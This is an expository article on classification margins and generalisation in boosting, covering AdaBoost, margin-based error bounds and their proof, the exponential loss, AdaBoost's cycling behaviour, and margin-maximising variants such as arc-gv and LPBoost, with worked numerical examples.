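# Classification margins and generalisation: from AdaBoost to deep neural networks

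## AdaBoost, voting margins and the puzzle they were meant to explain

The margin of a classifier on an example measures how decisively the classifier gets that example right. A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the letters of the alphabet for scanned characters, or "spam" and "not spam" for emails. Two classifiers can give identical answers on a set of examples but have very different margins, because one decides by a wide gap and the other by a narrow one. Since the 1990s, theorists have proved that large margins on the training data limit a classifier's error on new data. But researchers have disputed for more than twenty-five years whether enlarging the margins makes a classifier better, first for voting methods and later for deep neural networks.

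Vladimir Vapnik and his co-workers had already used margins to design the support-vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible gap. The dispute grew out of AdaBoost, a 1995 algorithm that builds one accurate classifier out of many crude ones. Experimenters noticed that AdaBoost often kept improving on new data after it had stopped making mistakes on its training data, although the theory of the time suggested it should get worse. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, proposed that growing margins were the reason.

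### Training error, generalisation error and VC-dimension

A learning algorithm receives n training examples, each an input with its correct label, and returns a classifier. The training error is the fraction of those n examples that the classifier gets wrong. In use, the important quantity is the generalisation error, the probability that the classifier gets a new example from the same source wrong. Experimenters estimate it by the test error, the error rate on examples held out of training. A classifier overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new data as a result.

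How easily that happens depends on how rich a class of classifiers the algorithm has to choose from. The standard measure of richness is the VC-dimension, named after Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that cut a number line at one place and make one side positive and the other negative have a VC-dimension of 2. They can produce all four labellings of two points, but no single cut can label three points in a row positive, negative, positive. When the VC-dimension is far larger than n, the class may be able to fit any labels on the training inputs, even random ones, and then a perfect fit is no evidence that the algorithm has found a real pattern.

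### One round of AdaBoost

AdaBoost needs a supply of base classifiers, which are simple rules from some class H of VC-dimension d. They are often small decision trees, which classify an input through a series of questions about its features. A procedure called the weak learner supplies them, and they only have to do a little better than guessing. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, compared the weak learner to a betting expert who cannot state a general theory of horse racing but can offer a rule of thumb that beats chance for any particular set of races. The gambler has to decide which races to ask the expert about and how to combine the answers.

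With two classes, which the formulas write as +1 and −1, the algorithm runs like this:

1. Give each of the n training examples the weight 1/n.
2. Obtain from the weak learner a base classifier h with a low weighted error ε, where ε is the total weight of the examples that h gets wrong.
3. Give h a vote of α = ½ ln((1−ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of every example that h got wrong by e^α and the weight of every example that it got right by e^−α. Then divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
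5. Go back to step 2, for T rounds in all. The final classifier adds up the votes for each class and outputs the class with the larger total.

Suppose there are ten training examples, each of weight 0.1, and the first base classifier gets three of them wrong. Its weighted error is 0.3 and its vote is ½ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.42. The weight of each mistake rises from 0.1 to 0.153 and the weight of each success falls to 0.065. The ten weights now sum to 0.917, and dividing by that sum leaves 0.167 on each mistake and 0.071 on each success, so the three mistakes together carry exactly half the weight. Freund and Schapire note that the update always brings the last classifier's weighted error to 1/2. The weak learner would therefore gain nothing by returning the same rule again, and has to find one that beats chance when the last classifier's mistakes carry half the weight.

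The vote formula gives more accurate base classifiers much larger votes. One with a weighted error of 0.1 gets a vote of 1.10, one with 0.4 gets 0.20, and one with 0.5 gets 0.

A base classifier's advantage, γ, is the amount by which it beats chance, so a weak learner with advantage γ always has a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ. Freund and Schapire proved that the training error of the combined vote after T rounds is then at most (1 − 4γ²)^(T/2), which is smaller than exp(−2γ²T). An error of 0.3 on every round means γ = 0.2, and each round then multiplies the bound by 0.917. With 10,000 training examples, the bound drops below 1/10,000 after 106 rounds. Training error is always a multiple of 1/10,000, so by then it must be zero. AdaBoost does not require γ to be known beforehand because it adjusts the votes to the errors that occur, which is why its name begins with "Ada", short for "adaptive".

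AdaBoost does not have to stop when the training error reaches zero. Each round multiplies an example's weight by a factor, so after t rounds the weight is proportional to exp(−y(α₁h₁(x) + … + α_t h_t(x))), where x is the input and y its correct label. An example that the vote gets right narrowly therefore has more weight than one it gets right by a wide margin. Even when the vote makes no training errors, AdaBoost keeps directing the weak learner towards the examples it gets right only narrowly.

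### The voting margin

To compare narrow wins with wide ones across different classifiers, theorists scale the votes so that they sum to one. A voting classifier is any classifier that predicts by a weighted vote of base classifiers, with non-negative weights on that scale. For one example, its voting margin is the vote weight on the correct label minus the weight on the wrong one. In AdaBoost's notation:

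margin = y(α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x)) / (α₁ + … + α_T)

If three voters have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the third is wrong, the correct label gets 0.8 of the vote and the wrong one 0.2, so the margin is 0.6. If only the second were wrong, the margin would be 0.4, and if only the first were wrong, it would be 0 and the vote would be tied. Margins run from −1, when every voter is wrong, to 1, when every voter is right, and a positive margin means that the vote is right. With more than two classes, the margin is the correct label's weight minus that of the strongest single wrong label. A correct label with 0.40 of the vote, against rivals with 0.35 and 0.25, has a margin of 0.05.

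The margin measures agreement among the base classifiers, whose votes cancel when they disagree. People usually read it as the classifier's confidence, and *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) still introduces it that way, but it does not estimate the probability that the answer is right.

The margin distribution of a training set is the fraction of its examples with margin at most θ, as a function of θ. At θ = 0 this fraction is the training error, with ties counted as mistakes. The rest of the distribution can change a lot while the training error stays at zero.

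### The "letter" experiment

The best-known illustration of the puzzle uses a dataset of 20,000 images of capital letters, made by randomly distorting letters from 20 fonts. Each image is reduced to 16 numbers, and the task is to identify which of the 26 letters it shows. Schapire and colleagues trained on 16,000 of the images and tested on the other 4,000, using decision trees grown by C4.5, a standard program, as base classifiers.

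A single C4.5 tree had a test error of 13.8%. Bagging, which grows each tree on a random resample of the training data and gives every tree an equal vote, had a test error of 6.6% with 1,000 trees. AdaBoost, also with 1,000 trees, had a test error of 3.1%.

After five trees, AdaBoost's combined classifier already made no mistakes on the training data, and its test error was 8.4%. The next 995 trees could not reduce the training error any further, and they made the classifier about 200 times larger, with more than two million nodes. Yet the test error fell by almost two thirds. On the 4,000 test images, the number of mistakes dropped from about 336 to about 124. That is far too large a drop to be luck in the choice of test images, although the curve comes from a single run of the algorithm.

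| Rounds | Training error | Test error | Training examples with margin below 0.5 | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 8.4% | 7.7% | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0% | 3.3% | 0% | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 3.1% | 0% | 0.55 |

The margins kept changing after the training error had stopped. After five rounds 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. Test error fell by 5.1 percentage points between those rounds, out of a total fall of 5.3, and after round 100 both the margins and the test error changed little. Across the datasets that Schapire and colleagues tried, bagging gave as many as half of the training examples the maximum margin of 1, but it left more examples with margins close to zero than boosting did. If margins explain the difference between bagging's 6.6% test error and boosting's 3.1%, the low end of the distribution must matter more than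 the high end.

Other experimenters, beginning with Harris Drucker and Corinna Cortes, had seen test error keep falling in this way. The pattern is common but not universal. Freund and Schapire (1999) acknowledged in their survey *A Short Introduction to Boosting* that AdaBoost sometimes overfits. Schapire (2013) gives an example in *Explaining AdaBoost*, where test error on a benchmark of heart-disease patients falls at first and then rises as the rounds go on.

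### Why the older bound predicted overfitting

Freund and Schapire's analysis of 1997 had included a bound on generalisation error. They reasoned that a vote of T base classifiers belongs to a richer class than a single base classifier does, and they showed that the VC-dimension of the richer class is at most 2(d+1)(T+1)log₂(e(T+1)), which is roughly T times d with a logarithmic factor. A general theorem of Vapnik's then limits the gap between training and generalisation error. Up to constants and logarithms, with high probability,

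generalisation error ≤ training error + √(Td/n)

Once the training error is zero, only the second term can change, and it grows with every round. With base classifiers of VC-dimension d = 10 and n = 10,000 training examples, the term is √(50/10,000), or 0.07, at T = 5 and 0.32 at T = 100. At T = 1,000 it reaches √(10,000/10,000) = 1, and the bound guarantees nothing, since no error rate exceeds 1. In the letter experiment the trees averaged more than 2,000 nodes each, so d was much larger than 10 and the term was larger still.

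The bound is even weaker once the constants and logarithms are restored. For T = 1,000 the VC-dimension formula gives about 251,000, some 25 times the number of examples. For T = 5 it gives 532, and Vapnik's theorem, at 99% confidence, then allows a gap of 0.99, so the bound gave no useful numerical guarantee even after five rounds. People instead read its growth with T as a warning that each extra round makes overfitting more likely. Freund and Schapire accordingly suggested choosing T either by minimising the bound or by watching the error on held-out data. They added in the same paper that in early experiments the generalisation error often kept falling, or at least did not rise, after hundreds of rounds.

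The growing upper bound is consistent with the falling error but does not explain it. Neither does Occam's razor, the informal principle behind the bound, by which the simpler of two rules that fit the data equally well should do better on new data. On the letter data, 5 trees and 1,000 trees fitted the training set equally well, but the 1,000 trees did much better on new data.

### The margin explanation and its rivals

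Leo Breiman, who invented bagging, had already argued that voting methods work mainly by averaging away the base learner's variance, the part of its error that comes from the random choice of training examples. Schapire and colleagues tested this with decision stumps, which are decision trees with a single split, on artificial data that let them rerun the learner 1,000 times. On the "ringnorm" dataset, boosting cut the stumps' error from 40.6% to 12.2% but raised the variance, by Breiman's definition, from 6.7% to 8.0%. Schapire and colleagues did not check whether that rise was statistically significant, but reduced variance can hardly explain the drop in error.

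A vote can be much more complex than its members, as a construction in the same paper shows. For each of the n training examples, take one rule that gives the correct label at exactly that input and the opposite label everywhere else, and a second rule that gives the example's label everywhere. Each rule is simple, yet an equal vote of all 2n rules gets every training example right, whatever the labels are. On any new input the votes tie, so the classifier has learned nothing beyond the training examples. Its training error is zero, as in the letter experiment, but its margin on every training example is only 1/n, whereas AdaBoost's margins on the letters were all above 0.5.

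Schapire and colleagues proposed that the error on new data depends on how large the margins on the training examples are, not just on how many of those examples the vote gets right. On their account, AdaBoost's test error keeps falling after its training error has reached zero because the algorithm keeps enlarging the small margins. They supported the claim about error with a bound that contains the margins and n but not the number of rounds, and the claim about enlarging margins with a theorem about AdaBoost. No upper bound on AdaBoost's generalisation error matched the known lower bound up to a constant factor until *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) gave one in July 2026, and its proof still uses margins.

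## Why a vote with large margins has a bounded error

Schapire and colleagues' 1998 bound applies to any voting classifier, whichever algorithm chose the base classifiers and their weights. One of them, Peter Bartlett, had already proved a similar bound for neural networks with small weights, and a slightly weaker version of the voting bound follows from it. The 1998 proof is more direct, and it needs only elementary probability when the set of base classifiers is finite.

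### The theorem

Suppose that the class H contains a finite number |H| of base classifiers, and that the n training examples are independent draws from the source that will also supply the new examples. Fix a small probability of failure δ, such as 0.01. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every voting classifier over H satisfies the following inequality for every margin threshold θ above 0:

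generalisation error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most θ) + c √( ln(n) ln|H| / (θ²n) + ln(1/δ)/n )

Here c is a constant that does not depend on the problem. The term with δ is usually negligible. For δ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, it adds about 0.0005 under the root. Without it, the complexity term is the square root of ln(n) ln|H| / (θ²n). The quantity ln|H| is roughly the length of a description that picks one base classifier out of H. For example, if ln|H| = 50, H has about 5 × 10²¹ members, and 73 bits are enough to identify any one of them.

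With n = 10,000, θ = 0.5 and ln|H| = 50, the complexity term without its constant is √(9.21 × 50 / 2,500), or about 0.43. It grows in proportion to 1/θ, so it would be 0.86 at θ = 0.25 and 2.1 at θ = 0.1. A larger θ reduces this term but counts more training examples as having small margins. The inequality holds for all values of θ at once, so we can look at the margins first and then pick the θ that gives the lowest total. It also holds for all voting classifiers at once, so it covers the one that AdaBoost built after seeing the training data.

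Many base classes are infinite, such as decision trees that can cut a continuous feature at any point. For a class of VC-dimension d ≤ n, Schapire and colleagues proved the same inequality with d ln²(n/d) in place of ln(n) ln|H|. *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025) has since reduced the logarithmic factors.

Neither version contains the number of voters, T. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the older bound's complexity term reaches 1 after 1,000 rounds, while the new term at θ = 0.5 is 0.44 after any number of rounds. The older term is smaller for about the first 190 rounds, but it grows with every round.

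### The proof

The margin of the full vote f on an example is the average, weighted by the votes, of +1 for each base classifier that is right and −1 for each that is wrong. The proof replaces f with a much smaller vote g that usually has nearly the same margins.

The weights in f are non-negative and sum to one, so we can treat them as probabilities and draw N base classifiers at random, allowing repeats. Let g be the average of these classifiers, with one equal vote for each draw. If f has three base classifiers with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, ten draws will typically include about five copies of the first, three of the second and two of the third. On any example, the expected margin of g equals the margin of f.

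There are infinitely many ways to weight the members of H, but at most |H|^N equal-weight averages of N of them. This set of averages depends only on H and N, so it is fixed before the training data is drawn.

For a single g in the set, the fraction of the n training examples with margin at most θ/2 should be close to the probability of such a margin on a new example. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to fall from its expected value. It implies that the probability exceeds the fraction by more than ε with chance at most exp(−2nε²). By the union bound, the chance that this happens for at least one g is at most the sum of the individual chances. The set contains at most |H|^N functions, and the margins of each can take only N + 1 values, so N + 1 thresholds cover every θ. The total chance is therefore at most (N+1)|H|^N exp(−2nε²),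 which is small once ε is a little above √(N ln|H| / (2n)).

**Comparing g with f.** On a fixed example, the margin of g is the average of N independent draws of +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality again, the chance that it exceeds the margin of f by more than θ/2 is at most exp(−Nθ²/8). The same bound holds for the chance that it falls below the margin of f by θ/2 or more.

These pieces fit together as a chain. If f gets a new example wrong, its margin there is at most 0, so the margin of g is at most θ/2, apart from a sampling accident of probability exp(−Nθ²/8). The union bound limits how often g has such a margin on new examples, given how often it has one on the training examples. And if g has a margin of at most θ/2 on a training example, then f has a margin of at most θ there, apart from another accident of the same probability. Adding everything up gives

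generalisation error ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most θ) + 2 exp(−Nθ²/8) + √( ln(N(N+1)²|H|^N/δ) / (2n) )

The threshold θ leaves room for the sampled vote g to differ from f. Half of θ covers the difference on new examples, and the other half covers the difference on the training examples. If θ were 0, there would be no such room, and g could easily classify examples differently from f.

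A larger N brings g closer to f but enlarges the set of small votes. Schapire and colleagues set N to (4/θ²) ln(n/ln|H|), which is of order ln(n)/θ². The sampling accidents then add 2√(ln|H|/n) to the bound. The term for the size of the set of small votes is about √(2 ln(n) ln|H| / (θ²n)), which matches the form in the theorem. Nobody has to compute g or choose N in practice, since both are used only in the proof.

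In the worked example N is 85. The sampling accidents add 0.14 and the union bound adds 0.46, so the complexity part of the bound, with all its constants, comes to 0.60 instead of 0.43. N would still be 85 whether f had a thousand voters or a million. Similarly, the sample a pollster needs depends on how close the race is and hardly at all on the size of the electorate.

Occam's razor favours simple classifiers, and a vote of 1,000 trees is not simple, but the proof shows that a vote with large margins is close to one that is. In the example, the simple vote uses 85 draws from H and gives nearly the same answers as the full vote. There are few votes this simple, so its training error is a reliable guide to its error on new data. The guarantee therefore extends to the full vote. When many margins are close to zero, it takes many more draws to reproduce the decisions of f, and the guarantee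 is weaker.

The proof for infinite classes differs only in that it counts the ways the class can label the points instead of counting classifiers. A class of VC-dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways, however many classifiers it contains. The logarithm of that number, about d ln(m/d), replaces ln|H|, which is why the VC-dimension version has an extra logarithm.

### How loose the bound is

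Schapire and colleagues wrote that their bounds are "greatly over pessimistic" as numerical predictions. They plotted the complexity term for a million base classifiers and a 1% chance of failure, and found that it becomes meaningful only with training sets in the tens of thousands. For the same million classifiers and n = 10,000, their approximation, √(2 ln(n) ln|H| / (θ²n)), gives 0.32 for θ = 1/2 and 1.28 for θ = 1/8. By the same formula, guaranteeing an error of 3% with ln|H| = 50 and θ = 1/2 takes about seven million examples, whereas AdaBoost reached 3.1% on the letter data with 16,000.

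The bound gives no useful limit on the error in the letter experiment. Each tree had about 2,000 nodes, or some 1,000 splits, and each split uses one of 16 features. The choice of features alone allows 16^1,000 trees, so ln|H| is about 2,800 before counting the possible cut points. With θ = 0.5, the complexity term in the two-class formula is then about 2.6 without its constant, but an error rate cannot exceed 1.

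The bound can still offer a reason for the shape of the error curve. During a run of AdaBoost, n and H stay the same, so only the margins can change the bound. On the letter data, the smallest margin rose from 0.14 after 5 rounds to 0.52 after 100. If θ is set just below the smallest margin, the complexity term shrinks by a factor of 3.7 over those 95 rounds and then hardly changes. Test error followed the same pattern, while the older bound rose throughout. This supports the margin explanation, but only the direction and timing match. The term falls from about 9 to about 2.5, and because both values are above 1, the theorem does not guarantee any fall in test error.

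The bound correctly gives no guarantee for the artificial vote of 2n rules that fits any labels on the training inputs, since that vote ties on every new input. All of its training margins are 1/n. If θ is 1/n or more, the fraction of training examples with margin at most θ is 1. If θ is smaller, the complexity term is far above 1, so the bound is at least 1 for every θ.

Schapire and colleagues called for tighter bounds but doubted that a perfect theory exists. A theorem that holds for every base learner and every data source cannot use the structure of a particular problem, which in practice strongly affects the error. They expected that simple functions of the training data might predict the error well on most real datasets, even without a proof.

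### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives an upper limit on the error. Large margins on enough data keep that limit low, but small margins do not imply a high error. A change that lowers the limit can also raise the actual error. Breiman soon reported experiments in which votes with larger margins did worse on test data. These results do not contradict the theorem, but they are evidence against using it as a guide to building better votes.

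The bound also depends on the whole margin distribution, so the minimum margin can be misleading. Suppose two votes both have n = 10,000 and ln|H| = 50. The first misclassifies 100 training examples and has a margin above 0.5 on the other 9,900. The second classifies every example correctly with a margin of 0.1, so it has the larger minimum margin and the lower training error. But without the constant, the first vote's bound is 0.01 + 0.43 = 0.44 at θ = 0.5, while the second's is above 1 at every θ.

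Comparing margins is fair only if the base classifiers come from the same class. The complexity term depends on the ratio ln|H|/θ², so doubling every margin does not improve the bound if ln|H|, the length of a base classifier's description, quadruples. In their experiments, Schapire and colleagues found that boosted stumps could not reach large margins, but they presumed that this did little harm because stumps are so much simpler than full decision trees. They also warned that different voting methods can lead the same tree-growing program to build trees of very different sizes, in which case the margins alone may not predict which method will do better.

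### Voting margins and support-vector margins

AdaBoost and the support-vector machine both add up weighted features of an input and predict the sign of the sum. AdaBoost's features are the answers of the base classifiers, each +1 or −1. A support-vector machine's features are numbers that describe the input, often a very large set of them produced by a fixed transformation. In voting, the weights sum to one and each feature lies between −1 and 1. For the support-vector machine, *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) uses a scale on which the squares of the weights sum to one and the feature vector has length at most 1. The margin is then the distance from the example to the boundary between the classes, with a minus sign if the example is on the wrong side.

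Vapnik had shown that linear classifiers with a margin of at least θ on this scale have a VC-dimension of at most about 1/θ², however many features there are, so the complexity term is of order √(1/(θ²n)), without ln|H|. The sampling proof also carries over. Instead of drawing voters, Allan Grønlund and colleagues (2020) randomly projected the weights into a space of about ln(n)/θ² dimensions and rounded them to a grid, so the union bound again covers only a limited set of simple classifiers.

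The choice of scale can make a large difference to the bound. Freund and Schapire considered a problem in which the majority of k features gives the correct label and the rest are irrelevant. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each +1 or −1, and k = 3. An equal vote of the three relevant features has a voting margin of at least 1/3. On the support-vector scale, each of the three weights is 1/√3 and the input has length 100 before rescaling, so the same classifier's guaranteed margin is only 0.0058. With 10,000 training examples, and ignoring constants, the complexity term is 0.28 for the voting margin and 1.7 for the support-vector margin.

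The advantage reverses when many features each carry a little information. If each of the 10,000 features independently matches the label 60% of the time, an equal vote of all the features has a margin close to 0.2 on either scale for almost every example. The complexity term is then about 0.46 for the voting margin and 0.05 for the support-vector margin, whose bound includes no penalty for choosing among the features.

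## How boosting enlarges margins, and how far

The margin bound holds for every voting classifier, whatever its margins, so it cannot explain why AdaBoost's margins grow. The explanation starts with a quantity that AdaBoost reduces in every round.

### The exponential loss

An example's score before scaling is s = y(α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x)), which is positive when the vote is right. The exponential loss of the vote is the average of e^−s over the n training examples. It equals 1 before the first round, when every score is 0. Breiman, Jerome Friedman and others showed that AdaBoost lowers this loss one base classifier at a time.

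An example's weight in AdaBoost is proportional to its e^−s, its share of the loss. Suppose that a new base classifier has weighted error ε and receives the vote α. It shrinks the terms of the examples it gets right by e^−α and enlarges the others by e^α, so it multiplies the whole loss by

Z = (1−ε)e^−α + εe^α

Z is smallest when α = ½ ln((1−ε)/ε), which is AdaBoost's vote, and its value is then 2√(ε(1−ε)). For ε = 0.3 this is 0.917, the sum of the ten weights before rescaling in the earlier example. Z gets smaller as ε falls further below 1/2, so the base classifier with the lowest weighted error reduces the loss the most. This kind of procedure is called coordinate descent because each step changes a single coordinate, here the vote of one base classifier.

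An example with a score of 1 is already classified correctly, but it still adds e^−1, or about 0.37, to the sum in the exponential loss. At a score of 3 it adds only about 0.05. The training error is the same in both cases, so the loss can keep falling long after the training error reaches zero.

A higher score does not guarantee a larger margin, though, because the margin is the score divided by the total vote. Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2004), in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost*, point out that a tiny loss is compatible with tiny margins. If a combined classifier has a margin of only 0.01 on every training example, multiplying all its votes until they total 1,000 reduces the loss to e^−10, about 0.00005, but leaves the margins at 0.01. Another algorithm could therefore minimise the same loss and end with very small margins, so AdaBoost's margins must result from the way it minimises the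 loss.

### Bounding the fraction of small margins

Schapire and colleagues proved that AdaBoost's loss falls fast compared with the growth of its total vote, A = α₁ + … + α_T. An example has margin at most θ when its score is at most θA, and then e^(θA−s) is at least 1. For all other examples e^(θA−s) is still positive. The fraction of examples with margin at most θ is therefore no larger than the average of e^(θA−s), which is e^(θA) times the loss. The loss is the product of the Z values and A is the sum of the votes, so the bound splits into one factor for each round:

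fraction of training examples with margin at most θ ≤ ∏ 2√( ε_t^(1−θ) (1−ε_t)^(1+θ) )

Here ε_t is the weighted error in round t, and the product runs over all T rounds. At θ = 0 this is the older bound on the training error. For larger θ, each round lowers the loss but also adds to the total vote, which raises the bound. If ε_t = 0.3 in every round, the factor per round is 0.956 at θ = 0.1, so the fraction of margins below 0.1 must shrink exponentially with T. At θ = 0.3 the factor is 1.04, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

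If the weak learner has advantage γ in every round, the factor is below 1 for every θ below γ. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* shows that for θ = γ/2 the factor is less than e^(−γ²). After ln(n)/γ² rounds, its bound on the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ/2 is below 1/n, so every training margin exceeds γ/2. With γ = 0.2 and n = 10,000, this takes 231 rounds, compared with 106 to guarantee zero training error.

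Further rounds raise the guaranteed margin to slightly more than γ, or 0.206 in this example. In practice the weighted errors tend to rise during a run, possibly towards 1/2, because the reweighted problems get harder, so an advantage that holds in every round may be very small. Schapire and colleagues note that the product bound remains useful if the errors rise slowly enough, but they could not say when that happens.

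### The largest possible margin

Whether a margin of γ is good depends on how large the minimum margin could be. We can find out by treating boosting as a two-player game. A reweighter distributes a total weight of 1 over the training examples, and a voter picks a base classifier. The voter receives the weight of the examples the classifier gets right minus the weight of those it gets wrong. This payoff is the classifier's edge, 1 − 2ε, so an advantage of γ means an edge of 2γ. If the voter spreads its choice over several classifiers and the reweighter puts all the weight on one example, the average payoff is the voting margin on that example.

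John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in such a game neither player loses anything by having to reveal a mixed strategy first:

smallest, over all reweightings, of the best edge = largest, over all votes, of the minimum margin

An infinite class H causes no difficulty, because n examples allow at most 2^n patterns of right and wrong answers.

If a weak learner has advantage γ on every reweighting of the training examples, the left side is at least 2γ, so some vote has a margin of at least 2γ on every example. The converse doesn't need a theorem. If a vote has a margin of at least ρ on every example, its average margin is at least ρ under any weights. That average is also the average edge of its voters, so at least one voter has an edge of at least ρ. From here on, ρ stands for the largest possible minimum margin.

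The smallest interesting game has three examples and three base classifiers, each wrong on a different example:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Example 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Example 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

If the reweighter gives each example a weight of 1/3, every classifier has an error of 1/3 and an edge of 1/3. Any other weighting helps the voter by giving some classifier a larger edge. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for example, h₂ has an error of 1/4 and an edge of 1/2. The voter gets a margin of 1/3 on every example by weighting the classifiers equally. If it instead gives h₁ half of the vote and the others a quarter each, the margin on example 1 drops to 0. So ρ = 1/3, which is twice the guaranteed advantage of 1/6.

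### AdaBoost's cycles

AdaBoost plays this game by letting the voter answer each reweighting with its best classifier. Its first six rounds, with ties broken in favour of the lower number, look like this:

| Round | Weights of the three examples | Classifier chosen | Weighted error | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | h₁ | 0.333 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 | h₂ | 0.250 | 0.55 |
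| 3 | 0.333, 0.500, 0.167 | h₃ | 0.167 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.200, 0.300, 0.500 | h₁ | 0.200 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.500, 0.188, 0.313 | h₂ | 0.188 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.308, 0.500, 0.192 | h₃ | 0.192 | 0.72 |

The weights never settle at 1/3 each, because every update raises the last classifier's weighted error to 1/2. Rudin and colleagues proved that on this problem the weights always converge to one of two cycles of length three, in which every weighted error is (3 − √5)/4, or about 0.191. The three classifiers' shares of the vote become equal, and the minimum margin tends to 1/3, the largest possible. The general bound for an advantage of 1/6 guarantees only 0.17. AdaBoost does better here because its weighted errors are far below the worst case of 1/3.

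Experiments before 2004 had suggested that AdaBoost always approaches the maximum margin. Rudin and colleagues disproved this with a problem of eight examples and eight base classifiers. A vote with weights 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 2, 1 and 1, each divided by 16, has a margin of 3/8 on every example. But AdaBoost can fall into a cycle among the first three classifiers. One is wrong on examples 1 and 2, another on examples 3 to 5, and the remaining one on examples 6 and 7, so the problem reduces to the three-example game and the minimum margin tends to 1/3. AdaBoost never chooses the other five classifiers once the cycle has begun, because one of the first three always has a lower weighted error. The closest of the five reaches an error of 0.198, at a point in the cycle where the chosen classifier has 0.191.

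The margin AdaBoost reaches also depends on which classifiers the weak learner returns. In a problem with four examples and five classifiers, AdaBoost reaches the maximum margin of 1/2 if the weak learner always returns the best classifier. If the weak learner may return any classifier with an edge of at least 1/2, AdaBoost can end with a margin of 1/3. The second case is closer to practice, because programs that grow decision trees are usually not guaranteed to find the best tree.

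Rudin and colleagues found cycles in almost every small random problem they tried. They proved that in any cycle, the examples that keep a positive weight all have the same margin, and every other example has a larger margin. But in one problem AdaBoost moved in and out of cyclic behaviour for thousands of rounds, and small changes to the starting weights produced very different runs. Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2012) therefore asked in *Open Problem* whether the weights always converge to a cycle.

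If AdaBoost always cycled, the theory would be simpler. Belanich and Ortiz (2012), in *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost*, show that if the weights reach a cycle, the convergence of the combined classifier follows easily. Beja-Battais (2023), in *Overview of AdaBoost*, incorrectly reported that Belanich and Ortiz had proved that AdaBoost always cycles. Wang (2026), in *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs*, gives a counterexample with 2,500 equally weighted examples.

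The counterexample joins two small boosting problems, A and B. Each example has one part from A and one from B, and each base classifier looks at only one part. AdaBoost works on the two problems in bursts of five rounds. Each burst shrinks the distance between that problem's weights and its own cycle by a roughly constant factor, which differs between A and B, and the next burst goes to whichever problem is further from its cycle. The share of bursts that go to A tends to about 0.4026. Wang proves that this limit is irrational, so the schedule never settles into a repeating pattern, which would make the limit a ratio of whole numbers. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro supplied the key arguments, and a computer-algebra program checked the finite calculations exactly.

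The final vote can converge even when the weights do not. In Wang's example, the share of bursts converges and the rounds within the bursts approach a fixed pattern, so each base classifier's share of the vote also converges. But assuming a cycle and analysing it is no longer a general way to find AdaBoost's margin.

### Changing the votes to reach the maximum

The product bound suggests a direct remedy. For a target θ, each round multiplies the bound by e^(θα)Z. AdaBoost chooses the α that minimises Z, which is the best choice only for θ = 0. The α that minimises the whole factor is

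α = ½ ln((1−ε)/ε) − ½ ln((1+θ)/(1−θ))

With ε = 0.3 and θ = 0.1, the vote falls from 0.42 to 0.32. The factor is now below 1 whenever θ is smaller than the classifier's edge, so the minimum margin can exceed any target below 2γ instead of stopping near γ.

Breiman's 1999 algorithm arc-gv uses this formula with θ equal to the minimum margin of the vote so far. A base classifier then gets a positive vote only if its edge exceeds the margin already reached. By the minimax theorem, such a classifier exists until the minimum margin equals ρ. Reyzin and Schapire (2006) state in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* that the minimum margin converges to ρ if the weak learner always returns the best classifier. They add that Ron Meir and Gunnar Rätsch could prove this only for a version that sets θ to the largest minimum margin of any round so far. Breiman used arc-gv in his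 experiments against the margin explanation, mentioned earlier.

Breiman's guarantee did not include a rate. Rätsch and Manfred Warmuth gave the first one in 2002 by keeping θ fixed at a target chosen in advance. If the target is v below ρ, the factor in each round is at most e^(−v²/2), so every training margin exceeds the target after 2 ln(n)/v² rounds. With n = 10,000 and v = 0.1, that is 1,843 rounds, and halving v quadruples the number. However, the user does not know ρ, so has to run the algorithm repeatedly to find a suitable target. Their AdaBoostV, published in 2005, removes this search by adjusting its estimate of ρ as it runs. Grønlund, Larsen and Mathiasen (2019), in *Optimal Minimal Margin Maximization with Boosting*, state that it reaches a minimum margin within v of ρ with O(ln(n)/v²) base classifiers.

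### Linear programming and small steps

Finding the best vote is also a linear program, a type of optimisation problem. It chooses the vote weights and a number m to make m as large as possible while keeping every training margin at least m. Listing all of H is usually impractical, so LPBoost, by Ayhan Demiriz, Kristin Bennett and John Shawe-Taylor, first solves the program for a few base classifiers. The solution also gives the reweighting that is hardest for them. The weak learner then looks for a classifier with an edge above m on that reweighting. If it finds one, LPBoost adds it and recomputes every vote, whereas AdaBoost never revises an earlier vote. If no such classifier exists in H, the minimax theorem implies that m = ρ, and the algorithm stops.

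LPBoost therefore finds the exact maximum if the weak learner searches exhaustively. The algorithm must eventually stop because there are only finitely many patterns of right and wrong answers, but this argument gives no useful limit on the number of rounds.

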